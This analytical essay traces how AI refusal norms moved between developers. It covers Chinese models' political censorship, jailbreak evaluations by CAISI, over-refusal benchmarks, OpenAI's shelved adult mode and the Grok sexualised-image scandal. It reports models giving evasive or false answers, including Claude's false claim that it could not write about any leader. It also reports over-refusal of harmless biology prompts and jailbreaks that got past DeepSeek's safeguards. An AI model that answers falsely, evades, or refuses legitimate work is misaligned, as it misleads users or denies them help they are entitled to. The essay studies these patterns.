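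When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi changed the subject to China in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. Whether the country was friendly to China made no difference. The models did not change the subject when asked about cuisine, geography or education, unless the question was about Taiwan.

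On the ten worst topics, China took over 24% of the answers in English and 59% in Mandarin. The share rose from 41% to 83% for Kimi, from 35% to 75% for DeepSeek, and from 8% to 62% for Zhipu's GLM-5, but stayed at about 14% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. This language effect is much bigger than the one Pan and Xu found, but they counted refusals of questions about China and tested older models.

Qwen did not show the same restraint about Taiwan. When asked about the island's national cuisine, it first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. CEIAS judged 97.5% of Qwen's answers about Taiwan to be censored, including answers to questions with no political content.

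CEIAS asked each question once in each language, used an AI made by an American competitor to score the answers, and reached the models through OpenRouter, where the companies hosting a model may add their own instructions. So the exact rates are uncertain, and the models might behave differently elsewhere. The most likely explanation is still that developers trained their models to recognise sensitive subjects, such as "political opposition", and that the models learned to respond to the subject whatever the country. That would explain why a Chinese chatbot recited slogans about Australia, which no regulator needed it to do.

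CEIAS also cites a stranger side effect, found by researchers at the security company CrowdStrike. DeepSeek R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and mentioning a politically sensitive context, such as use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to half. Nobody seems to have confirmed why. The effect resembles Betley and colleagues' finding that narrow training can have broad effects, although they trained models on code and the damage appeared in conversation.

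### Refusing to help with crimes

Chinese developers are strict about politics, but their models vary in whether they refuse ordinary harmful requests. Much of the evidence comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has an obvious interest in the outcome. In its AI plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its results on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

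In that evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. This shows that DeepSeek's refusals were easy to get around, but not that they were missing, because the published summary gives no rate for requests without the jailbreak. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the models from their weights, so the test left out any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

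GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, did better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and the jailbreaks made little difference. It also appeared harder to hijack than other open-weight models. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. These tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and a security researcher might set the same ones. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute later reported that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting such work either.

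GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. The comparison with the American models is somewhat unfair because CAISI tested them with their companies' external filters on, as customers would use them, and tested the Chinese models without filters, as someone who downloads the weights would run them. The results therefore don't show whether the American models themselves had learned to refuse more. It is also unclear how many of the refusals were useful, since the Claude Opus models and Kimi K2.6 refused many harmless biology prompts in *RefusalBench*.

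CAISI also tests political answers. By its scoring, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI has an interest in embarrassing a competitor, which is a reason for caution, but Pan and Xu independently found the same general pattern, as did CEIAS.

Chinese developers thus appear to put more consistent effort into political refusals than into refusing help with crimes. They have a strong reason to, because they must prove to a regulator that their models make political refusals before they can open for business. Differences in money and experience, or the decision to publish weights that others can alter, could also explain weaker safeguards against jailbreaks.

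### What Chinese developers kept

The technique of refusal spread to China mostly unchanged. Chinese chatbots answer as polite AI assistants and decline in familiar words. ChatGLM, for example, would apologise and explain that "as an AI assistant" it could only provide objective information. The state's standard accepts a refusal as a satisfactory answer, and GLM-5.2 uses refusals against hackers much as American models do.

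But these models often censor by giving evasive or false answers instead of refusing. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. Someone who asks about Estonia and receives a statement about non-interference, or who reads that Liu Xiaobo was Japanese, may not realise that anything is missing. Honesty was one of the three parts of Askell and colleagues' original scheme, and Chinese models have lost it on some political subjects, as well as gaining new refusals.

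Although China has a very different political system, its models kept the assistant form, perhaps because that form suits almost any set of values. They did not keep the political stance that usually comes with it. China's rules took effect nine months after ChatGPT's release, and DeepSeek's models gave the Party's view on many subjects even though they had probably learned from ChatGPT's answers. Whatever political stance the models inherited through their training data was weak enough that a developer legally required to change it could do so.

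This is weaker evidence about what a company free to choose its own norms could do. Most Chinese developers were building their first assistants, so they had no existing specification to revise. They also didn't have to compete at home with ChatGPT, which China began blocking in February 2023. A Chinese company that wanted to adopt the American norm and discuss Tiananmen openly would risk its permission to operate. It may be more constrained than any American developer, but the constraint is a current law, which would apply just as strictly if nobody had ever written down "helpful, honest, and harmless".

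Foreign customers had more choice, and many were willing to accept models with Chinese political training. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. An unusual political stance evidently didn't keep these models out of the world market, although downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, and a programmer who wants cheap code may never ask about Taiwan.

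### American models and other people's laws

The difference between American and Chinese models is not as simple as free versus censored. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models avoid criticising governments that punish criticism. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it asked ten models, one of them Meta's, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of those laws apply.

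On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

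DeepSeek's two models look quite ordinary among those tested, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger gap than either. It wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. In some of these refusals it falsely claimed that it couldn't make such material about any political leader.

Some caution may be reasonable, because the flyer request mentions a protest in the country concerned, and a flyer insulting the king could put a Thai protester in prison. Claude gave the risk to people as a reason several times, and most models refused flyers more often than limericks. But a model that refuses to write the flyer for anyone also refuses an exile in Sydney, who faces no such danger there.

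The Board couldn't determine the cause. Legal risk doesn't explain every result. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer against Turkey's president, although Turkey prosecutes his critics. Models may be responding to how sensitive a subject seems in their training data. The Nature study found that American models had evidently been trained on Chinese state media, and that GPT-4o's answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 84% of the time. Osmonbekov points out that neither study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.

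So a government can influence refusals in models it doesn't regulate, perhaps without trying. The wide variation between models suggests that developers can prevent this influence if they notice it. Google's two models had very different results, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups of countries.

### Taking the censorship out again

Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, developers elsewhere can also change what it refuses. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek R1 to remove the Chinese censorship and called its version R1 1776. It didn't need permission from DeepSeek or from China's internet regulator, the CAC.

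Retraining was a promising approach for R1 because the model seems to have learned many of the facts it left out of its answers. It would work less well on a model whose developer had kept the facts out of the training data. A company retraining a model can also miss subjects. For example, it might fix the answers about Tiananmen but not think to check whether the model writes worse code for Tibetans.

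R1 1776 changes little for people in China. To offer it to the public there, a company would have to register the service and pass the same political test as DeepSeek.

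## Did the mainstream developers stay where they were?

Perplexity removed refusals that another company had written. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all changed their own rules since 2023, which is evidence against lock-in because a convention doesn't bind its founders if they can rewrite it whenever they like. But a document is easy to rewrite, so we can learn more from the one time OpenAI tried to drop a well-known refusal from its main product and gave up.

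### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, had a short list of rules that ranked above anything a user or customer might ask for. According to *Introducing the Model Spec*, one of these rules was "Don't respond with NSFW (not safe for work) content". A less strict list of default behaviours included "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

Nine months later OpenAI loosened both. It wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. Models should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb. They should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully, "without promoting any particular agenda". OpenAI thus kept the neutral political stance but no longer wanted models to avoid the subject. The new version also told models to take clear positions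 on issues such as disinformation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

OpenAI narrowed its ban on sexual content. *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the new wording, which forbade erotica and extreme gore except in science, history, news, creative work and other settings "where sensitive content is appropriate". The user who quoted it thought ChatGPT might now be able to write such material, while another user thought the wording plainly meant the opposite. Their disagreement is understandable, since an exception for creative work could cover a great deal of erotica or very little.

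The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The old rule barred models from promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity, while the new one barred them only from breaking the law themselves. He also noticed that OpenAI had moved its fixed rules into the same ranking as everyone else's instructions, with its own at the top, so whoever controls the top level can change the rest.

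Later revisions continued in this direction for adults. OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users and companies building on its models can override. Under the October 2025 version, the model should obey instructions unless they fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", meaning an answer that helps only as far as is safe.

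This change is faster and larger than the theory of institutional inertia would predict for an established developer. However, changing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI reported that, on a test it wrote itself, its models followed the 2025 rules much better than its best system from the previous May. Outside tests of GPT-5.5 in 2026 were less favorable. The model refused many harmless biology prompts and mostly took the left's side on political questions, which is hard to reconcile with having no agenda.

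### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic published its first set of principles for Claude in May 2023. It drew them from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. During training, a model compared two answers and chose the one that better fit a principle. Many of the principles were instructions to choose the less harmful or less offensive answer, though a few were meant to discourage answers that sounded preachy or condemned the user.

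In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long constitution that gives reasons for its guidance and relies more on Claude's judgement. The company wrote that the risk of excessive caution was as real as the risk of doing harm, and that failing to help usually has drawbacks, even when it is the right choice. It wanted Claude to avoid faults such as refusing a reasonable request because of a very unlikely harm, adding needless warnings and lecturing people who hadn't asked for moral advice.

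Anthropic kept a short list of absolute prohibitions, including those on helping with mass-casualty weapons and producing sexual material about children. It also kept the mainstream approach to politics, so by default Claude doesn't volunteer its opinions on divisive political questions.

Since then, Claude has refused very few acceptable requests in Anthropic's own tests but many harmless biology prompts in *RefusalBench*. Anthropic seems to have decided that refusing harmless requests is a serious fault in most subjects but tolerable in a few dangerous fields.

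Meta moved furthest on politics. When it announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted to remove this bias. It reported that refusals on such topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to under 2% with Llama 4. It also said Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok did, and half as often as Llama 3.3.

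Meta compared how often Llama 4 and Grok showed a strong political lean, not which way they leaned, so it was not claiming that Llama 4 shared Grok's politics. Meta ran the test itself, but the Oversight Board's later results partly support the claim about refusals, since Llama 4 Maverick refused only requests about places that punish criticism of the authorities.

### Did Grok cause any of the movement?

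Meta chose Grok as its standard of comparison, which is the best evidence that Grok influenced a mainstream developer's idea of political balance. It is much weaker evidence that Meta reduced its refusals because of Grok. Llama 2's refusals had embarrassed Meta in 2023, and the company was already advertising fewer false refusals when it launched Llama 3 in April 2024.

Anthropic was concerned about evasive assistants before xAI, the developer of Grok, existed. Its December 2022 paper *Constitutional AI* set out to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, because earlier versions had tended to dodge difficult questions. The 2026 constitution states this concern more forcefully.

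OpenAI credited its revision to outside feedback, its research and its experience of running the models. It had also begun pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and said that early findings had directly informed some of the changes. OpenAI did not mention Grok, but this is weak evidence that Grok had no influence, because a company is unlikely to credit a competitor. The demand for erotica, however, clearly came from OpenAI's own customers. In a passage of the February 2025 document quoted in the same forum thread, OpenAI said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version. It was exploring how to provide one five months before xAI released Ani.

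Politics is another possible cause. Donald Trump returned to the presidency three weeks before OpenAI published the February version, and his supporters had long accused technology companies of censoring conservatives. All three developers therefore faced complaints from users, a new government and a permissive rival at the same time. Grok may have made them move sooner or further, but we can't tell how much from the dates alone.

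### Adult mode, from announcement to shelf

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer he was proud that the company had resisted easy ways to grow, such as adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recounts in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films.

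By the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, Altman rejected the norm directly, because he claimed a right to do something that other assistants refused to do and made no excuse for it. His argument was reasonable, since written erotica is lawful and refusing to write it protects few adults. The film comparison is less convincing, because a film doesn't adapt to the viewer or reply when someone says they are lonely.

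The planned departure was narrow. ChatGPT would produce explicit text for adults, but no explicit images, voice or video, and harmful sexual content would remain forbidden. OpenAI first scheduled the feature for December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without giving a new date. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, a spokesman told Axios that the company wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, but added that "we still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults".

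On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved its plan to release an adult chatbot. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, and that there wasn't yet enough "empirical evidence" (Engadget, *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*). It told AFP that it had "nothing further to add" (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

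### Six reported causes

Much of what the public knows about the decision comes from two newspapers that relied on unnamed sources, and other outlets repeated their reports. The evidence is better for some of the causes than for others.

| Reported cause | Original report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' objections | Wall Street Journal | Account of a meeting in January 2026 |
| Staff objections | Wall Street Journal and Financial Times | Employees' accounts, including one from a senior employee who left |
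| Investors' doubts | Financial Times | Two unnamed people |
| Errors in age checks | Wall Street Journal and Financial Times | Reported error rates, which OpenAI called normal for the industry |
| Priority for other products | Axios and Financial Times | OpenAI's own statements |
| Difficulty of training | Financial Times | Two unnamed people |

OpenAI had chosen its own council of wellbeing advisers, and they unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They thought erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way in. One adviser mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". But OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead regardless, and it was still promising adult mode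 in March, so the advisers' opposition alone evidently didn't stop the plan.

Altman's post had surprised many of his employees, who later raised concerns about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and people neglecting human relationships. Some asked whether erotica fitted the company's mission. The senior employee who left told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Another opponent, the vice-president for product policy, lost her job. According to Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, OpenAI said this was because of a sex-discrimination allegation, which she denies, and had nothing to do with her views on adult mode.

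Some investors wondered why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that this objection may have been decisive, which is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. Altman had apparently expected erotica to increase growth and revenue. The investors had recently seen Grok's sexualised images of real people cause an international scandal, so Grok's clearest influence on OpenAI may have been to make it more cautious.

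The age checks were a serious obstacle. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior, and at one point its system classed about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would let in about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that none would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI could treat more doubtful cases as children, but that would also lock out more adults, and Tom's Guide reports that some adults were already complaining about being taken for teenagers. Asking everyone for identity documents would reduce both errors, but users would give up some privacy.

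OpenAI's explanation, that it wanted to concentrate on other products, is probably at least partly true. In the same week it also closed Sora, its video generator, and executives were telling staff to drop "side quests" in favour of coding tools and business customers. But priorities don't explain everything, because a company that was merely short of engineers would have little reason to say it needed long-term research on emotional attachment first.

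### Was the model itself the obstacle?

Of the six causes, the training problem is the most direct evidence of inertia in the model. OpenAI's models had learned to avoid sexual content, and engineers reportedly found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers trained on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about illegal acts such as bestiality and incest, which the engineers had difficulty filtering out.

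The first difficulty comes from the old norm, since a model that had never learned to avoid sex wouldn't have to unlearn the habit. Any developer would face the second, including a start-up whose first product was an erotic chatbot, because sexual text on the web isn't sorted by what a company is willing to publish.

The hobbyists' experience suggests that the second difficulty is the bigger one. They remove refusals cheaply, so the habit of avoiding a subject can't be very deeply fixed, at least in open-weight models. But removing them tends to weaken the hard prohibitions too, including the one on child abuse. A hobbyist can put up with that result and OpenAI can't. Its engineers had to move one boundary and hold another one close by, for hundreds of millions of users, which is a problem of precision more than of persistence. (The Financial Times' sources may also have been describing early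 attempts that more work would have improved.)

Most of the other causes would also have applied to a company with no earlier norm to depart from. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and The Next Web reports that the company listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. Imperfect age checks would be dangerous for any popular chatbot that offered erotica. The investors' worry about reputation is harder to classify. People might be more shocked by an erotic ChatGPT because they are used to one that avoids erotica, but businesses might also avoid a supplier of erotica regardless of what it had sold before.

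The critics talked about children, addiction and mental health. Complaints from customers whose software depended on the old refusals would be clearer evidence of lock-in, but none of these accounts mentions any. The failure of adult mode therefore shows that this norm was hard for OpenAI to leave in 2026, but it only modestly supports the idea that the norm's history made it hard.

### Looser for adults, stricter for teenagers

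The Brazilian report *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) states that adult mode still had no launch date on 6 September 2026 and that ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied. Since then, OpenAI's major announcements on sensitive content have mostly been about tighter rules, especially for minors.

This tightening began while adult mode was still scheduled. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). In August 2026, it launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI changed the Model Spec again the same day, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer principles on how an assistant should relate to teenagers.

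In late October OpenAI said it would restrict what teenagers can learn from ChatGPT about weapons and security systems, even when their questions seem harmless, and would end conversations with users of any age who seemed persistently preoccupied with violence, according to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, which cites Reuters. The first measure is deliberate over-refusal. OpenAI has accepted that a 16-year-old writing an essay on the First World War may get a worse answer. Also in October, the attorneys general of eight American states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. In November OpenAI added warning screens and temporary suspensions for people who try to generate child sexual abuse material, which it already refused to produce (The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces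 new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*).

OpenAI no longer refuses the same requests for everyone. It has loosened its rules on discussion and fiction for adults, still refuses outright erotica, and has made its rules for children stricter than they were in 2022. Inertia can't explain the stricter rules, because the company had to decide on each new restriction.

### Washington as a customer

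The American government has also tried to change how assistants behave, mainly through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

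Taken literally, this is close to the mainstream norm. OpenAI had promised five months earlier to answer political questions without an agenda, so it could accept the second principle without changing its rules. The order also let companies show compliance by disclosing such things as system prompts and specifications, without having to hand over model weights.

The difficulty is who decides what counts as ideological. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and gave no comparable example from the right. A developer that wanted federal contracts might reasonably conclude that a left-wing lean would hurt its business more than a right-wing one. But the order also cited a real fault, a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes in its pictures, as Google's Gemini did in 2024. Several tests have also found that most assistants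 lean left.

The order is much weaker than China's rules. It covers only what the government buys, so a company can ignore it and still sell to the public, or build a separate version for officials.

### What Anthropic would not allow the military to do

The dispute between Anthropic and the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a much harder test. It was more about what a customer may do with a model than how the model talks, so it falls somewhat outside the norms for assistants. But here the government asked a mainstream developer to give up a limit that the developer cared about.

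Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Early in 2026 the defence department insisted that its AI suppliers allow any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to nearly everything but refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, something the law hadn't anticipated. He also argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons alone.

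The department held that elected governments and their laws should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. This position has considerable merit, since nobody elected Anthropic and a commander can't negotiate with a company in the middle of an emergency. Still, a supplier can normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose it thinks unsafe, and the department could have bought from someone else.

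At the end of February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a judge in California blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

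OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. In a statement quoted by Tom's Guide, it said the department could use its system "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI maintained that its contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly by referring to existing law. So the two companies professed similar limits, and the disagreement was largely about whether a supplier should be able to hold the government to limits beyond the law. Tom's Guide reports that the deal made OpenAI less popular, though it cites no poll, and that it reportedly led a senior executive to resign in protest.

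Anthropic was not locked in to its restrictions. Dropping them would have saved a contract, so it must have kept them out of conviction, or because it thought its staff and other customers would value them. It lost a very large customer but went on selling Claude to everybody else. A Chinese developer that refused a comparable demand from its government would probably lose its right to operate.

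## What pushed departures back: convention, customers or law?

A few weeks before Anthropic lost a large customer for keeping a restriction, xAI got into much wider trouble for lacking one. Around New Year 2026, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Governments, Apple and some of the people pictured put pressure on xAI, which gave way on some points but not others.

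xAI had meant to be more permissive about sex. It sold a "Spicy" mode, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* calls Grok the only mainstream model marketed as sexually permissive. Refusing to draw an imaginary naked adult is a discretionary refusal, and a company can reasonably drop it. Undressing a stranger is different because there is a victim, and sexual images of children fall under a hard prohibition that xAI itself claimed to enforce.

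It is less clear whether anyone at xAI decided to allow such pictures or the company just failed to prevent them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting on internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would fit neglect. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, takes the harsher view that xAI removed the safeguards or never built them because it valued speed and edginess above them.

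### Sixteen days

On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a way to alter real photos with Grok. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reports that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Because the account posted its pictures publicly, the women in them and anyone else could come across them.

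Officials reacted before the company did. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, record that Paris prosecutors confirmed an investigation on 2 January and that India's technology ministry sent X a formal notice the next day. On 5 January, the British regulator Ofcom demanded an explanation, and a European Commission spokesperson said, "This is not 'spicy'. This is illegal." On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, but the timing suggests they increased traffic.

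X first restricted Grok's image-making on 8 January, when it limited the feature to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make them. Britain's technology secretary called it "insulting" to offer the same service for money, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, 16 days after the feature appeared, X said that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

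### Counting the pictures

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH judged 12,995 of the sampled images sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. If the sample is typical, Grok made about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

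Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate, because a random sample of 20,000 measures a share of 65% to within about one percentage point. It matters more for the estimate about children. Each of the 101 images represents about 230 others, so with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image leaves more doubt about its estimate than the sampling does. It covered images of people in sexual positions, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably count. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and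 the number of victims or illegal images could be much lower.

The New York Times made its own estimate by running two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women and the other identified sexual images, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, equivalent to 1.8 million across the nine days. This is well below CCDH's figure but excludes men and children, so the two estimates are fairly consistent.

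Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. This could be true even if CCDH is right, because its count includes children in swimwear. Australia's online safety regulator had reviewed some reports about possible child exploitation and said none had so far met the legal threshold. Vergnolle goes too far in calling all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material. But some of the pictures were indefensible regardless of their legal classification. In one, described in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, a user turned a girl's before-school selfie into a picture of her in a bikini. It was still on X on 15 January, as were 29% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH had found.

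### Restrictions with holes in them

After 14 January, Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This looks like the keyword problem that caused Llama 2's false refusals, but here a narrow rule let harmful requests through. Grok's own app and website also kept generating sexual content in private.

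Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) concludes that the restrictions reduced abusive material but did not stop it. It reports that in February, Grok produced sexualised images of people in Reuters reporters' photos after the reporters said those people had not consented, and that in April, NBC News found Grok still publicly posting sexualised images of actors and pop stars. Nobody seems to have repeated CCDH's count, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

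Some restrictions applied to everyone, and others only to users in particular countries.

| Restriction | Date | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Only paying users can make images through Grok's X account | 8 January 2026 | Everywhere |
| Grok's X account won't make images of real people in revealing clothing | 14 January 2026 | Everywhere |
| xAI blocks sexualised images of real people where they are illegal | January 2026 | Some countries |
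| Standalone Grok won't make or show pornographic images | By October 2026 | Britain |
| Ani and other companions won't hold explicit conversations | By October 2026 | Britain |

The British restrictions are the easiest to explain. Ofcom asked for changes, and xAI made them only for users in Britain. If xAI had been following an industry convention about pornography, it would have had no reason to limit the changes to one country. The worldwide restrictions are harder to attribute because regulators, politicians, Apple and the press were all pressing the company in the same fortnight.

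### Where the official cases stand

The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia were the fastest response. Indonesia's government had found that Grok lacked effective safeguards, and Malaysia said it would restrict access until xAI introduced them. Both governments called their measures temporary. Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026) attribute the contrast with Europe's slower approach partly to differences between national laws.

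Ofcom still hadn't reached a decision nine months after it opened its case. In its October 2026 update, *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, Ofcom said that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now determine whether X had broken its duties under the Online Safety Act. If it thinks X has, it must publish a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. While investigating, Ofcom also discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this.

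Ofcom can't investigate how standalone Grok creates illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. xAI restricted the standalone service after talks with Ofcom, even though Ofcom had no power to order it to. xAI may have expected Parliament to close the gap in the law, or wanted goodwill while the case against X was open.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it submitted a risk report before deploying Grok's features, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Commission can impose interim measures, and opening a case doesn't prejudge its outcome, according to The Paypers' *European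 Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. The case was still open in early December. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for its paid blue checkmarks, advertising records and treatment of researchers.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. If the Commission confirms her reading, X's main breach will be its failure to do a risk assessment that might have exposed the problem. Platforms have that duty regardless of which requests their chatbots refuse.

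Privacy regulators have taken a different legal approach. Ireland's data protection authority is investigating whether X had a lawful basis for using people's personal data in this way, and Britain's has opened a similar case. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* argues that this approach changed how officials saw the problem. Under privacy law, making a sexual picture of an identifiable person could itself be an offence against them, whereas content moderation rules mainly cover what a platform does with existing pictures.

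In January, California's governor asked the state's attorney general to investigate, but Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted that month that Grok had kept operating in the United States with limited government intervention. In April, Musk ignored a summons to answer prosecutors' questions in France.

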